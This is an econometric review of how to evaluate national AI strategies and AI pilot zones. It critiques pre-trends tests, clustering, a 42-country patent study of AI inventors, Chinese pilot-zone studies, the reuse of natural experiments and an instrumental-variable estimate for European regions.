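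Roth (2022) showed in *Pretest with Caution* that this test often misses trends large enough to matter. Suppose there is one estimate from before adoption and one from after, each with a standard error of 1 point. The strategy has no effect, but adopters are pulling ahead by 1.96 points a year. The test detects that trend only half the time. The estimate after adoption is also 1.96 points too high, so it wrongly appears significant about half the time rather than 5% of the time.

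Roth also simulated linear trends in the settings of 12 published economics papers. In the worst case, a trend that the test would catch half the time caused a bias larger than the paper's estimated effect, and the 95% confidence interval contained the true effect only 24% of the time. Having many more units does not fully solve this. *Beyond the Illusion of Power* (2026) reports that in simulations with 1,000 units, compared with the roughly 200 countries that exist, the test caught a drift of 0.05 standard deviations per period 63% of the time.

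Passing the pre-trends test can even make the bias worse. Suppose adopters are on a rising trend but, by chance, have an unusually bad year just before they adopt. Measured against that low baseline, outcomes in both earlier and later years look higher, which hides the trend before adoption and inflates the estimated effect after it. Studies with this kind of bad year are therefore overrepresented among those that pass. In one of Roth's 12 settings, this selection roughly doubled the bias in the first year after treatment.

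Abadie and colleagues still recommend the test because it also screens out many bad studies. By their formula, if half of all studies have diverging trends and the test catches half of those, testing reduces the average bias unless passing inflates the bias by more than about 50%. Testing also helped in their simulations based on the divorce data.

A more basic problem for AI strategies is that the test, like matching on past outcomes in synthetic control, cannot reveal unequal exposure to generative AI before that exposure began to matter. *Difference-in-differences with as few as two cross-sectional units* (2024) makes the general point that passing the test is neither necessary nor sufficient for recovering the effect.

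### Bounding the effect when trends diverge

Researchers can ask how far trends would have to depart from parallel to overturn the result. Rambachan and Roth (2023), in *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends*, limit how much trends can diverge after a policy based on how much they diverged before it. In one version of their rule, the gap between adopters and other countries can change in any year after adoption, for reasons unrelated to the policy, by at most M times its largest yearly change before adoption. Setting M to 0 gives parallel trends.

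Suppose the largest earlier change in the gap was 1 point, and the estimated effects are 3 points in the first year and 5 in the second. The allowed error accumulates from M points in the first year to 2M in the second.

| M | Possible effect in year 1 | Possible effect in year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 5 |
| 1 | 2 to 4 | 3 to 7 |
| 2 | 1 to 5 | 1 to 9 |
| 3 | 0 to 6 | −1 to 11 |

These ranges leave out sampling noise. If the first-year estimate has a standard error of 0.8, the confidence interval extends about 1.6 points further on each side, and the result stops being significant once M reaches about 1.4, instead of 3. The full method also allows for noise in the earlier changes.

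Some results withstand much more divergence than others. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) estimated that Google's AI-written answers reduced visits to Wikipedia, but the effect was significant only up to an M of 0.40 with German controls and 0.35 with French ones. *A Fixed-Effects Causal Forest for Staggered Adoption* (2026) found that expanding Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes, reduced the share of people without insurance, and this result held even at an M of 5.

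How safe an M of 5 is depends on which earlier years count. In the Medicaid study, the largest difference in the few years just before expansion was 0.20 points, so an M of 5 allows a difference of about 1 point. Around the Great Recession, the difference had reached nearly 2 points. There was reason to leave those years out, since dropping them did not change the estimated effect. One odd year can also make the bounds too wide because, as *Beyond Pretrends* (2026) notes, the rule depends entirely on the worst earlier year.

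A shock that is new after adoption is harder to handle. *Trading Scope for Credibility in Difference-in-Differences* (2026) describes a case where a housing bubble produced most of an apparent policy effect, yet the rule classed the effect as robust. Rambachan and Roth's other main rule, which limits how sharply the difference in trends can bend, gave a range that included both zero and the full effect. Generative AI could cause the same error in evaluations of AI strategies. If the gap between two groups of countries hardly moved before 2022, even a large multiple of that movement is small, and the bounds will be too narrow. Researchers would do better to choose M by asking how much faster AI use would have grown in countries with more office jobs.

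It also makes sense to set the bounds separately for each wave of adopters, as *Cohort-Anchored HonestDiD* (2025) proposes, because waves can have different trends before they adopt.

### Why millions of patents do not add countries

A study of AI strategies may include millions of patents or inventors, but governments adopt strategies for whole countries. Anything else that happens to a country in the same year, such as a tax change or a recession, affects all of its patents together.

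Suppose the outcome is the share of a country's patents that later inventors cite, and national events typically move it by 3 percentage points. If about half of patents get cited, chance also moves the share by about 50/√n points, where n is the number of patents.

| Patents per country | Typical error in the country's figure (points) |
|---|---|
| 100 | 5.8 |
| 10,000 | 3.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.0 |

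Beyond 10,000 patents per country, adding more barely reduces the standard error. With 20 adopters and 20 other countries, the standard error of the difference between the two groups is about 1 point. A researcher who treated all 400,000 patents as independent would report a standard error of 0.16 points. An estimated effect of 0.5 points would then seem to be three standard errors from zero when it is about half of one.

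Researchers therefore *cluster* standard errors by country, which allows all observations from the same country to be correlated, across both patents and years. Roth and colleagues recommend clustering at the level at which treatment is independently assigned. Clustering by country may still be too fine, because EU members coordinated their AI plans from 2018 and so did not decide entirely independently.

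Clustered standard errors tend to be too small when there are few clusters, or when a few clusters largely determine an estimate. In Abadie and colleagues' divorce data, which cover 48 states, the estimates for the eight years furthest before reform came only from South Dakota, the last state to adopt. An estimate of an AI strategy's effect after eight years would similarly depend on the few governments that published one in 2017.

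A common correction is the *wild block bootstrap*. Researchers fit the model, randomly flip the signs of the leftover errors, using the same flip for every observation from a country, and refit it. They repeat this thousands of times to see how large an estimate chance alone would produce. In Abadie and colleagues' simulations, a pre-trend test that should have raised false alarms 5% of the time did so about 15% of the time with ordinary clustering and 4.9% with the bootstrap. But the bootstrap version detected only 31% of the real diverging trends, compared with 50% for ordinary clustering.

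When only a handful of countries adopted a policy, Roth and colleagues suggest alternatives such as permutation tests, which randomly reassign the policy among countries, much like the placebo tests for synthetic control. These alternatives require an assumption about how governments came to adopt the policy or about how errors are related across countries. No correction adds information, and a study of inventors in 42 countries has at most 42 clusters, however many inventors it includes. Chinese pilot zones offer more units, but they are all in one country.

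## A 42-country estimate of the effect of AI policies on inventors

Liu and colleagues provide the most direct cross-country estimate of what AI policies do. They followed AI inventors in 42 countries and regions from 2006 to 2019. After a country's first AI policy, its inventors filed about 9% fewer AI patents each, relative to inventors in countries without a policy, and a larger share of their patents were unlike anything else filed that year. The researchers conclude that governments pushed inventors towards riskier projects that take longer to produce results, but their tests give this only weak support. The study is also poor evidence about national AI strategies, because few of the policies it covers are strategies.

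### What the study compares

Liu and colleagues started with a US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) dataset that scores how likely each US patent document is to involve AI. They trained a classifier on the text of documents that scored at least 0.5 out of 1 and used it to find AI patents filed outside the US. This gave them 1,568,818 patent families, which are groups of applications for the same invention. For each inventor and year, they counted the patents and calculated a citation-weighted total, which counts each patent once and adds one for every later patent that cites it. They stopped at patents filed in 2019 so that each could be cited for at least five years.

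The policies come from the OECD's database, which lists more than 1,000 from 69 countries. Many of these are general innovation policies, so the researchers asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, ten times whether each entry was a national AI policy, and kept those that got at least seven yeses. Repeating the question reduces random errors but not consistent ones. The Medical Research Future Fund, which supports medical research in general, is still listed as Australia's first AI policy.

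It is unclear how many policies were left. Liu and colleagues give 120 in one passage and 188 in the next, both for periods ending in 2019. The larger number probably includes later policies, because *Innovation Policy and Inventors' Productivity*, a 2025 version of the same paper by Liu, Moshirian and colleagues, in one place gives the period for the 188 as 2011 to 2022. The main estimates use only the date of each country's first policy, so an error in that date matters much more than an error in the total.

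The researchers used a stacked difference-in-differences design and compared each inventor with their own earlier record. An inventor who files in only one year therefore contributes nothing to the estimate, and the average US inventor appears in 1.6 of the 14 years. The data also seem to include only years in which an inventor filed. If so, inventors who gave up patenting would drop out of the data instead of counting as zero.

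### Fewer patents, and slightly more novel ones

Liu and colleagues call a patent novel if no other patent filed in the same year has very similar text. The ranges below are 95% confidence intervals calculated from their published results.

| Outcome per inventor | Estimated change after the first policy | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Novel share of AI patents | +2.8 points | +0.6 to +5.1 points |
| Number of novel AI patents | +3.4% | +0.2% to +6.8% |
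| Number of AI patents | −9% | −15% to −2% |
| Citation-weighted total | −37.5% | −61% to +1% |
| Average citations per patent | −30% | −53% to +5% |

Every change is relative to the comparison countries. Patents per inventor rose in both groups, but more slowly in countries with a policy.

The 37.5% fall in citation-weighted output is the most striking estimate but one of the least certain, since it is significant only at the 10% level. The rise in novelty is small in absolute terms. Inventors in the data file an average of 1.47 AI patents a year, of which 0.36 are novel. Applying the estimates changes these figures to 1.34 and 0.37, or roughly 12 fewer ordinary patents for each extra novel one.

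### Patents outside AI fell just as much

An AI policy should mainly affect AI. Liu and colleagues therefore ran the same analysis on non-AI patents as a placebo test.

| Outcome per inventor | AI patents | Non-AI patents |
|---|---|---|
| Number of patents | −9.1% | −9.2% |
| Citation-weighted total | −37.5% | −33.3% |
| Average citations per patent | −30% | −36% |

The non-AI estimates are about the same size as the AI estimates, although the paper describes them as much smaller. They are statistically insignificant because they are noisier. The placebo test therefore suggests that something, such as a difference in economic growth, slowed all patenting in the adopting countries relative to the others.

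The researchers suggest that a fall in AI invention could spill over into other fields, since other technologies use AI. That may explain a small fall in those fields. But the regressions on non-AI patents have more than five times as many observations as those on AI patents, and it would be strange for a side effect on such a large group to match the direct effect. The 2025 version has better evidence for an AI-specific effect. Using Callaway and Sant'Anna's method, Liu and colleagues estimated that citations to non-AI patents fell only about a third as much as citations to AI patents.

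The same method weakens the result for patent numbers. In the 2026 version, it estimates no change in AI patents per inventor, although the text reports a decline in quantity across all the estimates. This method required logarithms, but they don't explain the difference, because a stacked regression with logarithms still gives a fall of about 6%. A zero effect would also be less surprising than a fall, because *Shaping Innovation* (Baquié, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that industrial policies in general do not, on average, raise domestic patent applications over four years.

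National differences affect the citation results. When Liu and colleagues control for GDP per head, the fall in citation-weighted output shrinks from 37.5% to 18%, and the fall in patents shrinks from 9% to 6%. GDP per head is a crude measure of a country's economy, so better measures might shrink the citation effect further.

The fall in patent numbers does not depend on the two largest countries, since it is 8% without the United States, 7% without China and 9% without both. Excluding China also matters because its first policy in the data dates from 2016. Until then, it could serve as a comparison for countries that adopted earlier, such as the United States and Japan, while its own AI patenting was growing extremely fast. The researchers report these checks only for patent numbers, so it is unknown whether the fall in citations would also remain without these countries.

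They also assigned adoption years to countries at random, up to 1,000 times, and about 3% of the runs produced a comparable fall. This is reasonable evidence that the result is not pure chance, though weaker than the original regression implies. Based on that regression's standard error, only about 0.5% of runs should produce a fall this large. The test also cannot detect a confounder, because the random dates are unrelated to whatever else happened in a country when it really adopted a policy.

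### Few of the first policies are strategies

Liu and colleagues give separate estimates for 25 countries, with the name and date of each one's first policy. Several have little to do with a national AI strategy:

| Country | First policy in the data | Year |
|---|---|---|
| United States | National Robotics Initiative | 2011 |
| Japan | High-performance computing project | 2012 |
| Germany | Strategy for automated and connected driving | 2015 |
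| Canada | Directive on automated decision-making | 2016 |
| Norway | Act on testing self-driving vehicles | 2017 |

Canada's directive covers the government's own use of automated systems. The researchers estimate that patents per Canadian inventor fell by about 8% after it, but rules for federal departments are very unlikely to have caused this. Because they had already coded Canada as treated, they count the C$125 million strategy of 2017, which could plausibly have affected inventors, only as a later policy.

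In 2025, Liu and colleagues defended the US date of 2011. The US government's 2016 plan for AI research lists the robotics initiative among the earliest relevant programmes, and AI's share of grants from the National Science Foundation, a major public research funder, rose from about 7% in 2010 to 10% in 2012. This is a fair case for treating 2011 as the start of greater federal support for AI, but not as the start of a strategy. A different date would change the study's long-run results completely.

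### The eight-year recovery comes from one country

Liu and colleagues argue that output follows a J-curve, in which it falls while inventors experiment and recovers once they find promising directions. Their main evidence is that patents in the top 1% by citations recover and are significantly above the comparison group by the eighth year after a country's first policy. The total number of patents stays below it. Since the data end in 2019, few countries can contribute to the later years:

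| Years since the first policy | Countries with data, out of 25 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 25 |
| 2 | 19 |
| 3 | 12 |
| 4 | 8 |
| 5 or 6 | 3 |
| 7 | 2 |
| 8 | 1 |

Only the United States reaches year eight, so the supposed long-run effect of AI policy is a comparison of American patents in 2019 with patents from places that still had no policy. The 17 places without a separate estimate, led by Taiwan and Israel, have about 85,000 AI patents in total, compared with 455,000 for the United States.

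American companies led the deep learning boom of the 2010s, so they very likely produced a growing share of the most-cited AI patents. A robotics grant programme is a poor explanation for that growth, especially since the researchers themselves remark that robots had yet to achieve major commercial success. The uncertainty is also larger than the published interval suggests. When the researchers estimated effects for single countries, they replaced their usual standard errors because these are unreliable with so few clusters. They kept the usual standard errors for year eight, although that estimate also depends on a single treated country.

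If US policy were dated from the 2016 research plan instead, the United States would have three years of follow-up and no country would have eight. Follow-up is even shorter for national strategies, with three calendar years of data for those published in 2017, counting the year of publication, and two for those published in 2018. The study has no follow-up data for the 46 countries that published their first strategy between 2021 and 2025.

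### Does riskier research explain the fall?

Some evidence fits the researchers' explanation. Countries where the novel share rose more tended to have larger falls in patent numbers (correlation −0.41). Among US patents filed from 2011 to 2019, those that acknowledged government funding were 17.6 percentage points more likely to be novel. But Liu and colleagues found in 2025 that this link was equally strong before 2011, so it does not show that the new policies changed anything.

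Three other results count against the explanation.

Novel patents are slightly more likely to get no citations, but much more likely to become major successes and about twice as likely to be in the top 0.1%. On average, they get around 19% more citations, according to estimates in Liu and colleagues' tables. Raising the novel share by 2.8 percentage points should therefore increase average citations by about 0.5%, so it cannot explain a 30% fall.

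The fall also starts too soon. In the 2025 version, Liu and colleagues show how the gap develops:

| Time since the first policy | AI patents per inventor | Citation-weighted total |
|---|---|---|
| Same year | −3% | −14% |
| 1 year | −8% | −35% |
| 2 years | −12% | −48% |
| 3 years or more | −15% | −56% |

By the paper's measure, an AI patent takes an average of 971 days (about 2.7 years) to develop. Most patents filed one year after a policy must come from projects that began before it, so a switch to riskier projects could hardly have cut citation-weighted output by a third within a year.

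Finally, many countries do not fit the pattern. Liu and colleagues found a significant fall in patents per inventor in 16 of the 25 countries, but the estimated novel share also fell in nine of those. Most of the nine are European, and the researchers acknowledge that novelty cannot fully explain the results there. They suspect that guidance and regulation limited inventors' freedom to explore.

### One set of estimates, two accounts

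The 2025 and 2026 versions report identical estimates for patents and citations but lead with different findings. In 2025, Liu and colleagues opened with the "counterintuitive" fall in productivity and blamed it partly on governments' poor choice of projects. In 2026, they opened with the rise in novelty, said the policies were largely achieving their aims, and presented the fall in productivity as a short-term downside.

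They also changed their account of US government funding. The 2025 version shows that before 2011, funded patents were 6 percentage points more likely than others to be in the top 10% by citations, and that this advantage shrank to about 1 point afterwards. They presented the decline as a failure to find the best projects. In the 2026 version, they omit the comparison with earlier years and argue that one should expect a shortage of breakthroughs if governments fund research that companies avoid.

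Both accounts are plausible, but the data that prompted an explanation are a weak test of it. A stronger test would be to predict how many years the recovery should take before checking countries that adopted after 2011.

The versions also describe the patent data differently. In 2025 the researchers reported classing a foreign patent as AI if its text closely matched at least one US AI patent, while in 2026 they reported using a trained classifier. Both versions give a count of exactly 1,568,818 patent families. Two such different methods would almost never produce the same count, so at least one description is probably wrong.

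### Strategy documents show little effect

Liu and colleagues also estimated effects separately for the OECD's four types of policy. An asterisk marks estimates that are significant at the 5% level.

| Type of policy | Novel share (points) | Patents per inventor | Citation-weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | +0.4 | −2% | −6% |
| Financial support | +2.4* | −9%* | −38% |
| Guidance and regulation | −2.3* | −8%* | −24%* |
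| Infrastructure, skills and other support | +3.6* | −14%* | −43%* |

The governance category includes national AI strategies, along with coordinating bodies, public consultations and government use of AI. Its estimated effect is near zero, and this is the closest the study comes to estimating the effect of publishing a plan. The null result for patents per inventor is fairly informative, since the confidence interval runs only from about −4% to +1%. The result doesn't cover other aims of a strategy, such as wider use of AI by firms.

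Estimates for the other types are harder to interpret. The researchers put each type in its own regression, but governments often adopt several types together, so the estimate for financial support probably includes some of the effect of infrastructure. European countries adopted most of the guidance and regulation, so the estimate for that type would also reflect anything else that slowed European patenting, including the EU's data protection rules.

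### Reverse causation and secrecy

Liu and colleagues doubt that governments adopt AI policies in response to a slump, partly because a government would have had to predict the timing of a decline perfectly to produce their results. This argument would be strong if output had dropped suddenly, but the gap widens over several years, so a government would only have had to act at some point during a gradual relative decline.

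The country-level results suggest that some governments adopted AI policies when their countries were already losing ground. Relative to the comparison countries, the number of AI inventors in adopting countries fell by about 6% between two years and one year before adoption. The researchers accept that countries already losing ground were more likely to adopt, so they do not attribute the later 25% fall in inventor numbers to policy. They do attribute the fall in total patents partly to policy, because patents had no significant trend before adoption. But patents fell almost as much as inventor numbers over the same early period, by about 5%, with a wider margin of error.

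Another possibility is that inventors kept working but disclosed less, since a patent makes an invention public. To test this, the researchers looked at military AI patents, where secrecy should matter most, and found no significant change. But their definition of "military" is very broad. It includes general categories for data processing and communication networks, and the regression has more than a third as many observations as the one for all AI patents. The test also misses commercial secrecy. A company that keeps a training method secret from competitors would reduce the patent count without innovating less.

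### Citations across borders

After a country's first policy, the share of its inventors' citations that go to foreign patents rises by 4.7 percentage points, and the share of citations to its own patents that come from abroad rises by 5.8 percentage points. Liu and colleagues interpret this as greater international exchange of knowledge. If they are right, one country's policy also affects inventors in other countries, and this interference makes the estimated effect more negative than the true one.

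The evidence for greater exchange is ambiguous because the share of citations from abroad can rise while their number falls. If total citations fell by 37.5%, the number from abroad also fell unless foreigners had supplied less than about 10% of them before the policy. A slowdown in domestic patenting could produce the same pattern, since there would be fewer domestic patents to cite earlier ones.

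Fang, Gu and Yan found in *AI Patents in the United States and China* that Chinese AI inventors rely more on advanced American knowledge than American inventors do on Chinese knowledge. Any benefits of US policy after 2011 would therefore have reached China, which was still a comparison country.

### What AI patents measure

Patent data cover many countries over decades and also carry economic information. Fang and colleagues found that listed companies with AI patents have higher market values in both the United States and China.

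But how researchers define AI patents affects both the total and the trend. *Measuring artificial intelligence* (2022) compared four methods, based on keywords, citations to scientific papers, and the classifications of the World Intellectual Property Organization and the USPTO. The keyword method found the fewest patents but the fastest average growth after 2010. A policy adopted in the 2010s could therefore seem to coincide with faster growth in AI patents under one definition than under another.

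The 42-country study uses a broad definition of AI. Liu and colleagues sorted their patents into eight fields, and machine learning, the field behind most recent progress, is the main field of only about 3% of the American and Chinese patents. Planning and control is the largest field in both countries, at nearly a third. So a strategy that greatly increased machine learning research might barely affect the total.

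Patents also miss research that scientists publish openly. The researchers give the example of the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, which its inventors described in a 2017 paper. Their results by target group fit this concern. Policies aimed at individual researchers, students and teachers are associated with a 13% fall in patents per inventor, and those aimed at the smallest firms with a rise of about 10%. Academics who receive more money may write more papers instead.

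Measuring publications instead of inventors could change whether Canada's 2017 strategy appears to have succeeded, since the strategy paid for professors. Liu and colleagues counted 118,679 Canadian AI publications from 2006 to 2019, nearly four times the number of Canadian AI patents. They reported these figures as summary statistics but did not estimate the effect of AI policies on publications.

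## Pilot cities and regions: evidence from inside countries

Researchers who compare cities or regions within one country can have hundreds of units instead of a few dozen countries. These places share a national government, a currency and most laws, so they also face the same shocks, such as tax changes and recessions. Many of these studies use China, where the government has named some cities but not others as AI pilot zones since 2019.

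Places in the same country can respond differently to the same shock. *AI as "Co-founder"* (2025) found that after the release of ChatGPT, the number of new firms in China grew most in the areas most exposed to AI, even when Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong province were excluded. If pilot zones tend to be in exposed areas, an estimate of their effect based on comparing them with other cities will include some of ChatGPT's effect.

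### How China chose its pilot zones

The Chinese government approved 18 "innovation and development pilot zones" for AI in less than three years. Seventeen are cities and one, Deqing, is a county.

| Approved | Zones |
|---|---|
| February 2019 | Beijing |
| May 2019 | Shanghai |
| October 2019 | Tianjin, Shenzhen, Hangzhou, Hefei |
| November 2019 | Deqing |
| January 2020 | Chongqing, Chengdu, Xi'an, Jinan |
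| September 2020 | Guangzhou, Wuhan |
| March 2021 | Suzhou, Changsha |
| November 2021 | Zhengzhou, Shenyang, Harbin |

Beijing and Shanghai got their AI pilot zones before the government had published any rules for choosing zones. China's Ministry of Science and Technology (2019) issued its *Guidelines for National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Development Pilot Zone* that August and invited other cities to apply. Applicants needed strong AI research teams, a core AI industry worth more than 5 billion yuan (about US$700 million), a published AI plan and a special AI fund. Provincial governments reviewed the applications, a panel of experts assessed them, and the ministry made the final choice, taking regional balance into account.

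The ministry promised the zones support through "policies and resources" without naming an amount, and told local governments to invest more of their own money. In return, the zones would demonstrate AI in fields such as medical care and transport, test new rules in areas like data sharing, and build computing infrastructure. The treatment is therefore mostly a national title, permission to experiment, and whatever each city decided to spend.

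These rules also determine the counterfactual. Chengdu without a zone would still have had an AI plan and an AI fund, because it needed both to apply. The best comparison would be cities that applied and failed. Cities just below the 5-billion-yuan line would also be useful, and evaluators of industrial policy use eligibility rules in this way. Most studies instead compare the zones with all other Chinese cities with available data.

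China usually pilots policies in stronger areas. Wang and Yang (2021), in *Policy Experimentation in China*, collected 633 policy experiments that the central government had started since 1980, and found that more than 80% took place in areas with better economic conditions than the areas not chosen. They attribute nearly half of this pattern to politics, such as local officials' hopes of promotion and their ties to ministers.

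### What the zones seem to have achieved

One of the more thorough studies is *Unlocking Green Growth* (2026), which covers 267 cities from 2007 to 2023. It measures "green economic efficiency", a score for how much a city produces given its inputs and its pollution. Using a regression with city and year fixed effects, the study estimates that a pilot zone raises this score by about 13%. Callaway and Sant'Anna's method also gave a positive effect, so the order in which cities adopted pilot zones probably does not explain the result.

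Selection is a bigger worry. The researchers accept that the government did not choose the cities at random, so they matched zone cities with similar cities that had no zone, and still found a positive effect. But they matched on characteristics such as income, population density and financial development, and not on the size of the AI industry, which was one of the ministry's main criteria.

The cities with zones are unusual. Of the 17, all but Suzhou are provincial capitals or other cities of high administrative rank, which the researchers call "central" cities. China has only 36 central cities, so at least 231 of the 267 cities in the data are not central. The researchers also found a positive effect among central cities alone. This result is more convincing than the main one because it compares the zones with about 20 other large cities.

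They found no significant effect in the other group and suggest that these cities lack the infrastructure and industries to benefit. That estimate must depend on Suzhou alone, or on Suzhou and Huzhou if they counted Huzhou because it contains Deqing. One or two cities are far too few to support an explanation.

The efficiency score also links cities, because it rates each one against the best performers in the data. If Shenzhen raises that standard, other cities' scores can fall even though nothing about them has changed, which makes the estimated effect larger.

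Covid-19 is a further problem because it struck China while the government was still approving zones. Large cities with many office and technology jobs could move work online more easily than mining or factory towns, and that difference could look like an effect of the zones.

*Artificial intelligence, green innovation efficiency, and public health benefits* (2025) studied Chinese firms from 2011 to 2022. It estimated that the zones raised an index of how efficiently firms turn green research spending into results by 0.017, and an index of how efficiently they turn that research into final outcomes by 0.014. The researchers argue that selection is less of a concern because central authorities designated the zones. But cities put themselves forward and had to show that their AI industry was already strong. It is more plausible that the ministry did not choose cities for their green innovation,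 although cities with strong AI industries probably have more innovative firms in general. The researchers also wrongly list Nanjing as a pilot zone. If they coded firms there as treated, their estimates partly compare the wrong groups.

Luo and Wu (2026), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Policy Empower New Quality Productive Forces?*, estimated that the zones caused a rise of at least 5.84% in an index of "new quality productive forces", an official term for growth led by new technology. The effect was larger in cities with stronger technological capacity. The policy may work best in such cities, or their index may have risen faster even without it.

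### Other programmes in the same cities

China has a separate set of AI "application" zones. *Applications of artificial intelligence and urban innovation performance* lists nine cities that joined between 2019 and 2021, and all except Qingdao also have an innovation zone. Shanghai got both in 2019, so no analysis of yearly data can separate their effects there.

Researchers have credited both kinds of zone with improving green innovation. Hao and Rui (2026), in *Artificial intelligence policy and the distortion of green innovation*, found that listed firms filed fewer low-value green patents relative to real inventions after their city became an application zone. Because the two groups of cities overlap so much, either programme or both could have caused the improvement, as could whatever made these cities attractive to both programmes.

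Even the start dates differ between studies. The study that listed the nine cities counts an approval in the second half of a year as starting the next year, while the study of the 267 cities counts it from the year of approval. This choice would move the start date for ten of the 18 innovation zones, which were approved in the second half of a year.

Earlier programmes may also distort the estimates. Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Big Data Development, AI Applications and Total Factor Productivity*, found that the older national big-data zones raised listed firms' productivity and use of AI. Shanghai and Chongqing have both a big-data zone and an AI innovation zone. If the benefits of the big-data zones were still growing after 2019, a study of the AI zones would wrongly attribute some of those benefits to the AI zones.

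China had also approved 173 national high-tech zones by 2022, according to *The Impact of Industrial Zone* (2023). The ministry's guidelines required AI applicants, in principle, to already have one of these zones or a similar innovation zone, so this overlap is part of the policy's design.

Researchers usually handle such overlaps by adding the other programme to the regression. The 267-city study did this for a broadband programme, and the study of firms' green innovation did it for low-carbon city pilots. Each estimate either barely changed or stayed significant, but neither check covers the application zones or the big-data zones.

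### Many outcomes from one set of approvals

In a *natural experiment*, some places get a policy and others don't, in a way that researchers can treat as roughly random. At least 15 studies have used the approvals of the 18 innovation zones as a natural experiment. Besides those above, they include *Artificial intelligence policy and urban resilience* (2026), *Enterprise AI applications and stock price crash risk*, *Can artificial intelligence applications improve food supply capacity?* and *Leveraging artificial intelligence policy for inclusive and sustainable youth entrepreneurship*. *Artificial Intelligence and Corporate Sustainability* (2026) reports that the zones improved a combined score for firms' profits and social responsibility. *The impact of AI development on labor income share of enterprises* (Zeng and Zhao, 2025) reports that they increased the share of firms' income that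 goes to workers.

Any one of these results could be right, but each test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of finding an effect where none exists. If the zones had no effect and researchers tested 15 independent outcomes, the chance of at least one false finding would be 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or about 54%.

Heath, Ringgenberg and colleagues (2022), in *Reusing Natural Experiments*, simulated the problem with real financial data. They invented a law that US states adopt at different dates, altered 10 of 293 outcomes so that the law affected them, and tested its effect on all 293. On average, the usual tests found the 10 real effects and about 25 false ones.

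The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 15 outcomes, a result would need a p-value below 0.33%. This is stricter than necessary when outcomes are related, as a firm's profits and productivity are. Heath and his co-authors prefer a method by Romano and Wolf, which resamples the data to take these links into account. They used it to calculate how large a *t-statistic* (the estimate divided by its standard error) a new finding needs. These are their thresholds for policies with staggered adoption:

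| Position of the new outcome among those tested | t-statistic needed |
|---|---|
| 1st | 1.96 |
| 5th | 2.53 |
| 10th | 2.77 |
| 20th | 2.99 |

They applied the thresholds to published studies of US state laws that make corporate takeovers harder. Researchers had tested 114 outcomes and found 73 significant effects, of which only 28 remained significant.

Some of the Chinese results would probably fail too. When the researchers who studied firms' green innovation controlled for low-carbon pilots, their estimate of 0.014 was significant at the 5% level but not at the 1% level. Its t-statistic was therefore between about 1.96 and 2.58, which would be too low for the tenth outcome tested.

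No one knows exactly how many outcomes researchers have tried, because many who find nothing do not publish. Heath and his co-authors also suggest ordering outcomes by how closely they relate to the policy's purpose, so that the threshold is lower for intended effects. For AI pilot zones, firms' use of AI would come early in the order and the risk of a stock price crash would come late.

These corrections deal only with chance. If the zone cities were already growing faster than others, many outcomes related to growth would improve after 2019, and larger t-statistics would not show that the zones were the cause. Studies of the zones share this problem, so 15 of them provide much less evidence than 15 independent studies would. Wang, Han and colleagues, for example, studied "green high-quality development" in 282 cities from 2007 to 2023, using nearly the same data and question as the 267-city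 study.

### Public research money in European regions

Researchers can also study how much a government spends in each region. Simple comparisons are again misleading, because governments may send research money to regions already strong in AI or to weak ones that need help. One solution is an *instrument*, a variable that changes the policy for reasons unrelated to the outcome.

Evgenidis, Fasianos and Papapanagiotou (2025), in *Can Public R&D Drive AI Innovation?*, studied regions of the EU and UK from 2003 to 2021. They trained a classifier on patent texts and labelled about 209,000 of 1.37 million European patents as AI, then assigned the AI patents to regions by where the inventors lived. Their instrument for public research and development (R&D) spending in a region combines national defence R&D per person in the previous year with the share of the region's workers who had public sector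 jobs in 2002. The idea is that wars and international tensions drive defence budgets, and that higher budgets bring more money to regions with many government workers.

They estimate that 1% more public R&D leads to 0.27% more AI patents per person. An ordinary regression without the instrument gives only 0.05%.

An instrument must change the policy and affect the outcome *only* through the policy. This one meets the first condition, since a 1% rise in defence R&D goes with a 0.43% rise in regional public R&D. Researchers cannot test the second condition directly, and here it is doubtful. The study measures public R&D as spending by the government sector, which would leave out defence money that goes to private companies. Evgenidis et al. note that in some countries, particularly France and the UK, defence contracts pay for much of the publicly funded R&D that firms carry out. Such contracts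 could lead directly to AI patents.

The size of the resulting bias depends on how much of the instrument's effect on AI patents comes through defence contracts with firms. The estimate equals that effect divided by the instrument's effect on public R&D, or about 0.12/0.43 = 0.27. If the contracts produced half of the 0.12, the true effect of public R&D would be 0.06/0.43, or about 0.14.

The researchers attribute the gap between 0.05 and 0.27 to errors in the regional spending data, which would pull the ordinary estimate towards zero. This is plausible, because they had to fill in data for up to a third of the years for some regions. But a direct effect of defence spending would also produce such a gap, and they cannot tell the two explanations apart. They also report a Sargan test in support of the instrument, but that test requires more instruments than policy variables, and they describe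 only one instrument.

The 267-city study also uses an instrument, the number of telephones per person in a city in 1984 combined with internet use today. The same weakness is more obvious here, because internet use can change a city's economy in many ways unrelated to pilot zones. The researchers treat the result only as supplementary evidence.

### From local gains to a national effect

Even a perfect estimate of a pilot zone's effect on its city would not give the effect on the country. Suppose that no city would have gained or lost any firms without the policy. After the government approves a zone, the city gains 10 firms, but 6 of them moved from comparison cities, so the country gains only the 4 new ones.

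| Comparison cities | Average change in each | Estimated effect | National gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6 | 16 | 4 |
| 6 | −1 | 11 | 4 |
| 250 | −0.02 | about 10 | 4 |

As with researchers who move between countries, adding more comparison cities brings the estimate closer to 10, which is correct for the zone but two and a half times the national gain of 4. To find the national gain, researchers would have to trace where the firms came from, for example through business registrations, and subtract those that moved from elsewhere in the country.

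Local policies in China shift firms from place to place. *University Locations, Firm Entry and Geographic Agglomeration* (Lin, Ha and Zhu) found that new university campuses attracted firms within 20 km but reduced the number of new firms 25 to 50 km away. Each additional campus in a district cut the entry of knowledge-intensive firms in the same city's other districts by 10.6%. In city-level data, moves between districts would correctly cancel out, but moves between cities would not.

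Benefits can spread as well. Lu, Zeng and Huang (2026), in *The Effect of Big-Data Pilot Zones on Regional Innovation Capacity*, estimated that these zones raised innovation more in neighbouring areas than in the zones themselves. If AI zones work the same way, comparing them with their neighbours would understate the national gain. Evaluators therefore cannot assume that a local estimate is too high, and have to measure the effects in other cities.

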